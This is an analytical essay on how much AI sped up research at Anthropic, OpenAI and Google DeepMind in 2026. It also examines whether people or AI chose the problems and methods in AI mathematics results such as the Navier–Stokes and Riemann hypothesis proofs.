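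In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same document gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. Given this uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no scientific importance, but it determines which side of the threshold the company is on.

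METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it relies on them for access and acknowledges that it could lose that access if it criticises redactions. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

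Suppose training compute and better algorithms each normally contribute half of the growth in effective compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast as before to double the overall growth rate. If algorithms normally contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experimental compute has not sped up, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so progressing 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra's guess for the present multiple is about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

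A tenfold uplift would be hard to get from coding alone. Kwa (2026), a personal note by a METR researcher with which some colleagues disagree, estimates what faster coding can do. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI gives no help with the other half, a standard economic formula gives:

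uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

By the same formula, a tenfold uplift from coding alone would require a hundredfold increase in code. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by the second quarter. It may have risen much further by October, but probably not to 100 times. Either AI was also helping with the rest of the job, which includes judgement, or the true uplift was well below tenfold.

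Self-reports are weak evidence for choosing between these. In a May survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI tools had made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Kwa recalls an earlier experiment in which software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) judged that the staff survey results in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the wording.

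### What code counts can show

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and research systems. That figure is little evidence of taste, because a model could write that much code whether it decided what to build or only carried out an engineer's detailed plan. Anthropic says that engineers direct and review the work, and that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

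Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. This figure is a little closer to a measure of judgement, because the model has to work out for itself part of what the person wants. But Anthropic's figures are unaudited, and the company published them days after filing to sell shares.

The amount of code does help test one version of the practical reading, in which extra implementation is useless without extra judgement. Suppose every project needs an hour of coding and an hour of other work, and neither can replace the other. If coding became instant, researchers would spend all their time on the other work, so they would complete twice as many projects and write twice as much code, but Anthropic's staff wrote eight times as much. Kwa concludes that coding can partly replace other work,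 for example when a researcher tests three options instead of thinking hard about which one to test.

This conclusion depends on the code being useful. A rough estimate from the earlier experiment with developers is that AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same result. If so, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's more cautious model gives an uplift of about 2. Researchers may also ask for things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. If AI had sped up the other work too, the amount of code could have grown a lot even if neither kind of work could replace the other.

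In April, Anthropic described the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment" and considered the overall speed-up well short of a doubling.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gives more detail on how researchers divide the work with AI. OpenAI had aimed to have an "automated research intern" by that month, and by its own measurements it succeeded. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

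An intern in this sense does not need to be able to choose research problems, because someone else has to define the task. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide when to scale up.

Within those limits, agents do a lot of work. By mid-August they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth of users used more than $7,000. Researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although they had more compute too.

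OpenAI classified its agents' output by research phase as deciding, designing, building, running, analysing or communicating. Use of agents grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. This fits the view of AI as an implementer, but the amount of output is a poor measure of influence. An agent may need only 50 words to recommend dropping a project but 50,000 to write the code for it. Agents also make small research choices while building and running experiments, and OpenAI would count that output as building or running.

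People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. These interventions may have ranged from correcting a poor research decision to supplying a missing password, but OpenAI does not separate them.

A safety restriction in August gives indirect evidence on how much it matters to choose experiments well. OpenAI moved work on its Astra models to more secure systems, and in the following week the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59%. Researchers quickly used the chips for other work, and work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. So they seem to have had plenty of other experiments waiting for compute, which is a premise of the case for taste. OpenAI does not report whether the new experiments were nearly as valuable as the ones they replaced. If they were, better choices would matter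 less than that case suggests.

OpenAI gives no estimate of how much faster its models are improving overall. It expects progress to lag behind these measures of activity, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and compute may become a tighter limit.

### A steady pace at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's figures show that a high share of AI-written code does not guarantee faster progress. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that the laboratory had found no significant speed-up and that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

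*AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？*, a Chinese-language commentary (无限研究所, 2026), reports that AI was making 91.3% of code changes by September, at least as large a share as Anthropic had reported in May. But only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add a change to the shared code) counted as fully autonomous, meaning a person gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI several times or rewrote important parts.

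These figures do not measure who chooses the experiments. A change can count as fully autonomous even if a person asked for it, while another can need five rounds of instructions just because the AI misunderstood a file format. The figures suggest that human attention may limit the pace. If each change needs 20 minutes of steering, an engineer can handle at most 24 in an eight-hour day, however quickly AI writes the code.

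The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, later gave a more optimistic account. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is far less than the full autonomy that Anthropic's definition requires. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he did not say the process runs by itself.

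Both accounts may be true. The code figures end in September, before Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. AI can also be a major cause of progress without speeding it up. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory might slow to 70% of its old pace without AI but maintain that pace with AI. The index would then rise steadily, even though AI was responsible for 30% of the progress. The quick releases are weaker evidence, because a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

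DeepMind's and Anthropic's indexes may not be comparable, so the contrast between the laboratories could partly come from how each measures progress. If the contrast is real, one possible reason is that Anthropic's staff spend less time steering each change, but there is no figure for Anthropic to compare with DeepMind's. Another is that DeepMind's models gave less help with research judgement than Anthropic's did.

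### Acceleration under human direction

None of these records tests the strict reading, because people supplied taste throughout. The records all fit the supply reading, but they don't test it either, because no laboratory tried running the research without people.

The doubling at Anthropic counts against a pessimistic version of the practical reading, which holds that AI must take over choosing problems before it can speed up research by a useful amount. It counts much less against the version that Kokotajlo and Lifland defend, because a doubling is well below the fivefold gain they expected from superhuman coding.

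It is also unclear whether Anthropic's agents lacked taste. METR's faster period began in October 2025, two months before the sharp rise in experimental taste that Jaffe and Sherburn measured. In April 2026, when Anthropic saw gains mainly in execution, it estimated that the speed-up was well below twofold. By October, METR estimated that it was about twofold. Better experimental taste could explain the increase, but so could more and faster implementation, and the two estimates used different methods.

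Several years of progress at double the usual pace would be stronger evidence than one. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures, algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year, as have the people and chips behind it. Doubling that pace means a ninefold gain in efficiency every year, which requires research effort to grow ninefold a year too. If people and chips still only triple, AI's contribution must also triple every year to sustain the doubled pace. Several years of this would show that AI's help was compounding under human direction, but not that progress would keep accelerating with a constant staff and stock of chips.

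If human judgement is the limit, the speed-up should level off once AI does nearly all the implementation and people have no time left to direct more of it. A laboratory would see this first in how researchers spend their days and how long finished results go unreviewed. It would also help to know whether the gains come from tuning or from new ideas. In the public contest to train a small model quickly, METR found that shallow and moderate ideas produced most of the gain, but its estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic are among the redacted evidence.

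Toner and colleagues suggest measuring the share of experimental compute that goes to experiments designed by AI. This is the most useful missing number, and OpenAI's breakdown of agent output does not include it. If the share at Anthropic was 5% while the pace doubled, people were supplying nearly all the taste, and most of the acceleration came from faster implementation. With a share of 60%, AI's own experimental taste may already have caused much of the acceleration.

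## Who chose the problems and methods in AI's mathematics results

The decisions AI makes are easier to see in mathematics, where each result answers a stated question and a computer can often check the proof. In mathematics, problem selection means choosing which question to try to answer. The closest equivalent of experimental taste is the ability to choose an approach and judge from partial results whether to continue. In 2026, AI answered questions that people had tried and failed to answer for decades. In the best-known cases, people chose the question, but their contribution to finding the approach ranged from almost nothing to a great deal.

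| Result | Who chose the problem | Who found the approach | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance disproof (May) | OpenAI staff, by testing a model on a collection of Erdős's problems | The model | Unclear |
| Jacobian counterexample (July) | Apparently Levent Alpöge of Anthropic | Alpöge and Claude, in unclear proportions | Unclear |
| Ten decade-old problems (about August) | OpenAI staff | Apparently the model | About 490 problems, according to a rumour |
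| Navier–Stokes blowup (September) | OpenAI staff, after hearing a rumour | AI agents, with staff passing ideas between groups (disputed) | The other Millennium Prize problems in the same effort |
| 372 sets of results (October) | OpenAI staff | Mostly the model, after a single prompt | About 3,600 problems |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Alpöge | Alpöge at first, then increasingly Claude | Unclear |

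An attempt ends when it produces a proof or when someone decides to give up. The Navier–Stokes effort is the only one with much detail available about who made that decision.

### From Erdős's problems to a rumoured 500

The unit distance problem is to place points on a flat page so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős posed it about 80 years ago and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a kind of square grid. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model built a more elaborate grid in a higher dimension, where extra symmetries put more pairs at the same distance, and then flattened it onto the page. OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof, and one of them, Will Sawin, soon improved on the construction.

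OpenAI had not singled out this problem. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company as saying it was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and The Algorithmic Bridge also traces the breakthrough to OpenAI's usual evaluations. The model found the approach, but Erdős had decided 80 years earlier that the question was worth answering, so the result fits the supply reading.

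AI systems may have found their approaches partly through patience rather than taste. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who thinks AI often gets its most surprising results by "persevering down the paths that a human may have dismissed". A model that can follow a hundred paths in a week has less need to guess which ones are worth following than a person with one year to work on the problem.

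In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about rules that turn three numbers into three others by addition and multiplication alone. Such a rule stretches or squeezes space by an amount called its Jacobian determinant. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the conjecture implies that no two inputs can give the same output. Alpöge's rule turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

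(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can confirm this in a few minutes. Hammersley (2026) reports in *Frontier models, transparency and trust* that mathematicians had checked and discussed the example within a day.

The example is easy to check but was hard to find, because a rule that almost works gives little indication of where to look next. Someone had to decide to search for a counterexample rather than a proof, and to search among rules of this form. Alpöge announced that he had found it using Claude Fable 5, but that doesn't show which of these decisions were his or how many searches failed. The result is therefore weak evidence about Claude's research taste, though it is good evidence of what he and Claude can do together.

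About two weeks later, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not improved for at least a decade. An internal version of its Astra model had found the solutions. People then wrote the manuscripts with the same model's help, according to an OpenAI statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed its prompts or how many problems the model had failed to solve.

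The number of failures matters because anyone can look like a good judge of problems by trying many and announcing only the ones that worked. On Mathstodon, a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a blog's rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems. If so, its success rate was 2%, slightly below the rate at which Karpathy's autoresearch found useful changes.

It would also raise the total cost. OpenAI said that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000, which could mean all ten together, although Willison took it to mean each one. If failures cost as much as successes, the total would be fifty times the cost of the successes alone, or $100,000 on the first interpretation and $1 million on the second. A leading laboratory could easily afford either sum, so it would not need to know in advance which problems the AI could solve.

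### 10,000 agents and the people directing them

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The open question was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a flow can blow up under a smooth outside force.

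OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the decisions behind the work in unusual detail. On 1 September, OpenAI staff heard a rumour that others had solved two of the Millennium problems. OpenAI had just begun training a much stronger model, so the staff decided to try it on every Millennium problem still open and a few other problems.

The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Proving either of the first two would show that flows stay smooth, and proving either of the others would show that they can blow up. OpenAI's staff gave different versions to separate groups of agents, so nobody had to guess which answer was right. A mathematician working alone would have had to guess, and might have lost years by guessing wrong.

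They also set some easier problems. One was the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth a fluid's motion. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours, which surprised the staff.

The staff then judged that Navier–Stokes had become the most promising target. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received this guidance. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

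Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents generated the mathematical ideas. People chose the problems, noticed that the Euler result had changed the odds, decided which attempts to abandon and arranged for good ideas to spread. They changed direction because of a partial result, as a good research director does. If the Euler group started with the rest, this change came with less than 40 hours to go.

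It isn't clear how much the staff's direction helped, because OpenAI did not run a second set of agents without it. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. More than half went to other problems, including Euler, even though the staff had moved agents away from most of those problems. If the staff had not moved them, that share would presumably have been larger, but the agents on Navier–Stokes might still have found the proof a week later.

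### Why the origin of the method matters

The night before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted that he and Alpöge had shown that the Euler equations can blow up. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted the method they were using for the full Navier–Stokes problem. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this and said that the model had solved Euler independently and by totally different means. The magazine reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, but OpenAI maintains that the proofs differ significantly.

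How strongly a theorem counts as evidence of an AI's research taste depends on who thought of the method. Suppose there are 50 plausible ways to construct a fluid flow that blows up, only one works, and testing each one takes 1,000 agents four days. A laboratory that tests them in random order will need about 25 tests on average. One that has heard which kind of construction looks promising may need only one or two. A one-sentence hint could then help more than a tenfold increase in compute, and the person who gave it would have supplied most of the taste.

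If the agents arrived at the method themselves, the Navier–Stokes proof is strong evidence that AI can choose a good approach to a very hard problem, given a lot of compute and some direction. If the method came from Buckmaster and Alpöge, the proof mainly shows that AI can carry out someone else's plan. People have mistaken the source of an idea before. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of Erdős's problems, when it had found existing solutions in the literature, as eWeek recalls.

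Even if OpenAI's denial is entirely accurate, outsiders may still have influenced its work, because its staff acknowledge that a rumour prompted the effort. A rumour with no mathematical content is still useful, because it suggests that a problem open for 90 years can now be solved. This rumour was partly wrong, but it led OpenAI's staff to a good choice of problem. They believed that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes, and learned only after finishing that the pair had a solution to a version of Euler.

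A method could also have reached the model through training. OpenAI wrote that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), the company also said that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced the model.

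Dated records of the agents' messages would settle part of this by showing when an agent first proposed the method and what the staff had just told it. OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts, and publishing them would help outsiders too. But prompts can't show what a model learned in training. To test for that, OpenAI could repeat the effort with a model whose training data ended before the pair began their work, and see whether it chose a similar method.

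### Guiding Claude to the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function in the vertical strip between 0 and 1 lie on the strip's centre line, at 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The proof filled 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

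Choosing the Riemann hypothesis took little judgement about importance, since mathematicians had regarded it as one of their most important questions for over a century. Recognising that it had become solvable was harder. OpenAI's September effort covered every open Millennium problem, including this one, so OpenAI's staff had already tried it and moved their agents elsewhere. Alpöge completed a proof less than three months later. He may have judged the problem's prospects better, guided the work better or had a better model, but no evidence shows which of these explains his success.

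In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This suggests that a person chose the broad strategy and the AI made more of the decisions once the remaining steps were narrower.

The quotation is short, and how much Alpöge contributed depends heavily on when Claude pulled ahead. If Alpöge rejected nine bad strategies in the first week and Claude did everything after that, he contributed very little of the labour but perhaps most of the taste. If Claude proposed all ten strategies and he only agreed with the best one, he contributed much less. A log of the proposals Alpöge turned down would be better evidence of Claude's taste than the finished proof.

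### 4,000 problems and a single prompt

OpenAI used much less direction for its largest release. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), they form 372 sets of related results, each of which may contain a main finding, supporting arguments or alternative proofs. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems.

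OpenAI gave the model these problems, about 4,000 in all, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model did not choose them itself. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, does not explain how staff drew up the list. Staff could not have needed a strong opinion about each of so many problems, but every open problem on such a list is there because a mathematician once thought it worth stating.

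Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) and Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) both report OpenAI's claim that almost all the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This fits a trend during the year toward less human guidance. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how the company's staff worked with a model by hand in February on ten research problems that mathematicians had set as a test. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that after this "chaotic sprint", the company believed an unreleased model could solve such problems with a simple prompting strategy.

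A single prompt can still contain a lot of human judgement. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other prompts contained only the problem or also a suggested method.

A suggestion in the prompt could have made a large difference to one of the results, which concerns a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. The problem is whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers, but they could not extend the proof to fractions because nobody had found a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's 62-page proof avoids such a definition. The model would have had to choose that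 approach itself if the prompt only stated the question, whereas adding "do not try to define the whole numbers" would have given away an important part of the idea.

The same proof depends on two other new results in the release. Staff may have put all three questions on the list, or the agent may have worked out that it needed the two results and set out to prove them. In the second case, the agent chose some problems itself, though only in pursuit of a goal that people had set. OpenAI could easily show which happened by publishing the order in which the agents took up the problems.

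### What the failures cost

The model made progress on roughly 9% of about 4,000 problems, producing 372 sets of results. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 234, or 6% of the problems attempted. OpenAI counts another 27% as solutions to special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the 372. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

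These rates depend heavily on which problems are on the list. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, and the fall to 9% more likely reflects a different set of problems than a weaker model. Well-known problems do not seem to have been harder for the model. The release includes 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics. That is 18% if OpenAI tried all 500, about twice the overall rate, and more if it tried fewer. Well-known problems may come with more literature to build on, or OpenAI may have been more eager to publish partial results about them.

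The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive subscription service. Leech and colleagues' very rough guess is that this used 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. By that guess, the Navier–Stokes result used 6,500 to 130,000 times as many tokens as an average October result.

The three hours are an average over the results, so they don't show how long the failed attempts took. If each failure also took three hours, OpenAI used 12,000 hours in all, or about 32 per set of results and 51 per full solution. The true figures may be higher, because an agent can stop when it finds a proof but may otherwise continue until its budget runs out. Even so, 51 hours is very little for a question that specialists had failed to answer.

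Choosing a problem well requires judging whether the answer would be worth having and whether anyone can find it. When attempts take little effort, the second judgement is much less necessary, because a laboratory can try every problem on its list. This is good evidence that an AI doesn't need to know in advance which problems it can solve. It doesn't show whether an AI needs to judge which answers are worth having, because someone other than the model had already made that judgement for each problem.

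The release also includes an important exception to the single prompt, a 199-page paper in which the model proved that no zeros of the zeta function lie to the right of 7/8. By symmetry, none lie to the left of 1/8 either, so the proof ruled out zeros in a quarter of the strip six weeks before Alpöge proved the full hypothesis. The mathematician Frank Calegari called it an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH" (the Riemann hypothesis). If he is right, a person with conventional taste would probably not have chosen it as a goal. But OpenAI says the result did not come from its standard procedure, and it is unclear whether the model or OpenAI's staff decided that 7/8 was worth proving.

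Some mathematicians object to a company making these choices at all. According to TechSpot, the independent group advising OpenAI on its releases asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. OpenAI declined, so its staff still decide which open problems its strongest model will attempt.

### Finding problems and ranking them

A model that wrote its own list of problems would need less human input. In mid-October an essayist predicted that OpenAI was about to claim it had a model like this. theHigherGeometer quoted the passage on Mathstodon on 23 October without naming the essayist. The essayist wrote that AI laboratories were trying to establish that their latest systems had early signs of "research taste" in mathematics, and predicted that OpenAI would let an internal model called Bel work on one problem from a mathematician's area, then say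 that it can "autonomously find and exhaust all related problems" in that person's research programme.

OpenAI's announcements of the Navier–Stokes proof and the October release contain no such claim, though both came out before the essay. Leech and colleagues also use the name Bel for the model that proved the 7/8 result, so the essayist was apparently writing about a real system. The shared name does not confirm the plan, which is best treated as a rumour about what a company intended to say.

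Such a demonstration would still be interesting because it would go beyond anything in the October release. The model would start with one question instead of 4,000 and have to come up with the rest. But related questions are easy to produce by varying an old one. Starting from the unit distance problem, a model could generate questions about points in three dimensions, points on a sphere, two permitted distances instead of one, or triangles instead of pairs. It could produce hundreds of these without being able to tell which would teach mathematicians something. A person would also have chosen the first problem, and therefore the area.

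The demonstration is a poor test of ranking because it has the model "exhaust" the related problems. Suppose the model finds 200 of them and can solve each in three hours. It can finish them all in 600 hours, whatever order it picks. Ranking matters only when there isn't enough compute to try everything. At the October success rate, the model would solve about 19 of the 200, and someone would have to decide which of the remaining 181 deserved an effort on the scale of Navier–Stokes. OpenAI also couldn't show that the model had found every related problem, since there is no complete list to compare with.

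A better demonstration would measure the two abilities separately. Twenty mathematicians could each list 30 unpublished questions from their own research and rank them by importance, without showing the list to anyone. The model would receive one question from each list, write any number of related questions, and rank them by importance.

Suppose the system writes 500 questions for one mathematician, and these include 24 of the mathematician's 29 questions that it has not seen. That would be an impressive result for finding problems. But if only two of the 24 are in the system's own top 29, its ranking is hardly better than chance, since a random order would put one or two there. If each attempt took few resources, a laboratory could ignore the ranking and try all 500 questions. But an AI laboratory short of experimental compute might be able to try only 29. If it followed the ranking, 27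 of those would be questions the mathematician had not thought worth writing down.

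## Whether success in mathematics carries over to AI research

To find a long proof, an AI system has to choose which lemmas (smaller statements used in the main proof) to prove, which approaches to abandon and which half-finished arguments to develop. These choices resemble a researcher's choice of experiments, so a system that makes them well in mathematics might also choose experiments well in AI research.

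Suppose a proof needs 20 successive decisions, each with three options, only one of which leads to the proof. Choosing at random would succeed about once in 3.5 billion tries. A system that chose correctly 90% of the time would need about eight tries. But if each wrong choice were immediately obvious, a system with no judgement could test the options at each step and would need at most 60 tests. So how much judgement a proof requires depends on how quickly bad choices become obvious. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that it will help to prove the theorem, so choosing lemmas well still matters.

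In an interview with Epoch AI that predates the breakthroughs of 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt gave another reason to expect skill at mathematics and AI research to go together. He thought that in mathematics, as in other fields, the biggest obstacle to AI doing good work on its own was that models could not do tasks that take a person six months. He expected AI to do good mathematical research at around the time it could handle software projects of that length.

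If Litt is right, the same general improvement raises performance in both mathematics and AI research, so success in mathematics is a sign of progress in AI research even if no skill carries over. The timing is loosely consistent with this. Jaffe and Sherburn measured a sharp rise in experimental taste from December 2025, and OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture five months later.

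In the same interview, Litt also said he found models strong at proving inequalities, where they could explore by writing code, but weak in algebraic geometry, where they mostly searched the literature and added a step or two. If skill did not carry over from one part of mathematics to another, it might not carry over to a different science either. The gap between areas of mathematics has since narrowed. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, credits AI with "groundbreaking contributions across many areas of mathematics". But he adds that OpenAI's October release made "barely a dent" in the general problems of the Langlands program, a network of conjectures that links number theory to other fields.

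It is also hard to tell from a finished proof how much judgement went into it. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, the Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh compares his solution to a competition problem with the one found by AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. The task is to find all positive whole numbers *a* and *b* for which the greatest common divisor of *a*ⁿ + *b* and *b*ⁿ + *a* stays the same once *n* is large enough. Venkatesh used a standard strategy, looking at remainders after division by a prime number, and gradually worked out that *ab* + 1 was important. AlphaProof went straight to remainders after division by *ab* + 1.

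Venkatesh suggests that AlphaProof may in effect have tried many divisors to see which simplified the problem, though its choice would look like wonderful intuition in a person. Search can replace intuition here because a computer can try a thousand divisors in moments, but trying a thousand designs for a large language model would take more chips than any laboratory could spare.

Until recently, someone who settled a famous problem had usually shown good judgement too. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) argues that the goals of mathematics, such as solving problems and developing new theories, used to advance together, so success at one was a fair proxy for success at the others. He warns that this can stop being true when AI developers concentrate on one goal. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would then be weaker evidence of taste in an AI system than in a person.

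### Great results from someone else's list

The same results can instead support the view that AI can make great advances without taste in choosing problems. At a July panel recorded in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich pointed out that an AI system given 1,000 problems might solve only 1%. That would still be ten good papers a year, which would be a superb career for a person.

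This is good evidence that whoever solves a problem need not have chosen it, but weaker evidence that nobody has to choose. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, imagines a computer or a monkey that conjectures every possible mathematical statement in alphabetical order. This would generate open problems automatically, without any taste. But an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10³⁴ strings of 20 symbols, nearly all nonsense or trivial. A list of 4,000 open problems is valuable because mathematicians have already discarded almost everything else.

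In *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) point out that when every proof took painstaking effort, mathematicians naturally concentrated on problems they found interesting. They didn't have to define "interesting", because the literature grew slowly enough for the community to correct its mistakes. Mass-produced proofs remove that pressure, so people may have to choose problems deliberately.

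The results therefore count against the claim that AI needs to choose its own problems, at least while good lists of problems last, and they fit the supply reading. AI research also has some ready-made goals, such as training a model of the same ability with less compute. But a goal like that is much less specific than the unit distance problem given to OpenAI's model, because it leaves open which of many possible changes to investigate.

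### What mathematicians mean by taste

Mathematicians often use "taste" to mean a sense of which questions will be fruitful. At the panel, Venkatesh said of choosing a problem, "You have a sense that there's some richness there." Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, finds Fermat's Last Theorem far more interesting than Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. His reason is that attempts to prove Fermat's theorem opened up new questions for generations, and the eventual proof connected two very different ways of thinking.

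Taste also includes inventing the right concepts. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026) describes what he considers his second-best theorem. It was straightforward to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that "something like" it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. One of those definitions later helped him settle a well-known conjecture, and other researchers developed the new language in a 700-page book.

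Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation started at an even earlier stage. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) points out that Turing first had to notice that a clerk following a rulebook could be treated as a mathematical object. Nobody could have listed this as an open problem, because the terms needed to state it did not exist.

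Whether success in mathematics carries over to AI research depends partly on whether taste can be right or wrong. *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* (Woit, 2022) announced a talk by Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, called *Is mathematical interest just a matter of taste?*. If interest is only a preference, an AI system that learns it has learned about mathematicians but not much about research. In the comments on the post, Peter Shor proposed a test that does not depend on preference. He suspects good taste when a theorem from one field turns out to be exactly the tool that another field needs. Another commenter, Eric Lehman, thought AI might do well at this because it can know far more past mathematics than any person, which may help it recognise what will be useful.

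AI has produced one result that meets Shor's test. According to Kontorovich, a week after OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, people used its techniques to settle the unrelated sum-product problem, again by showing that the expected answer was wrong. This supports the view that success in mathematics carries over to AI research, where good ideas also tend to be useful beyond the problem that prompted them. But the model was trying to answer Erdős's question, so it may not have recognised that its method would be useful elsewhere.

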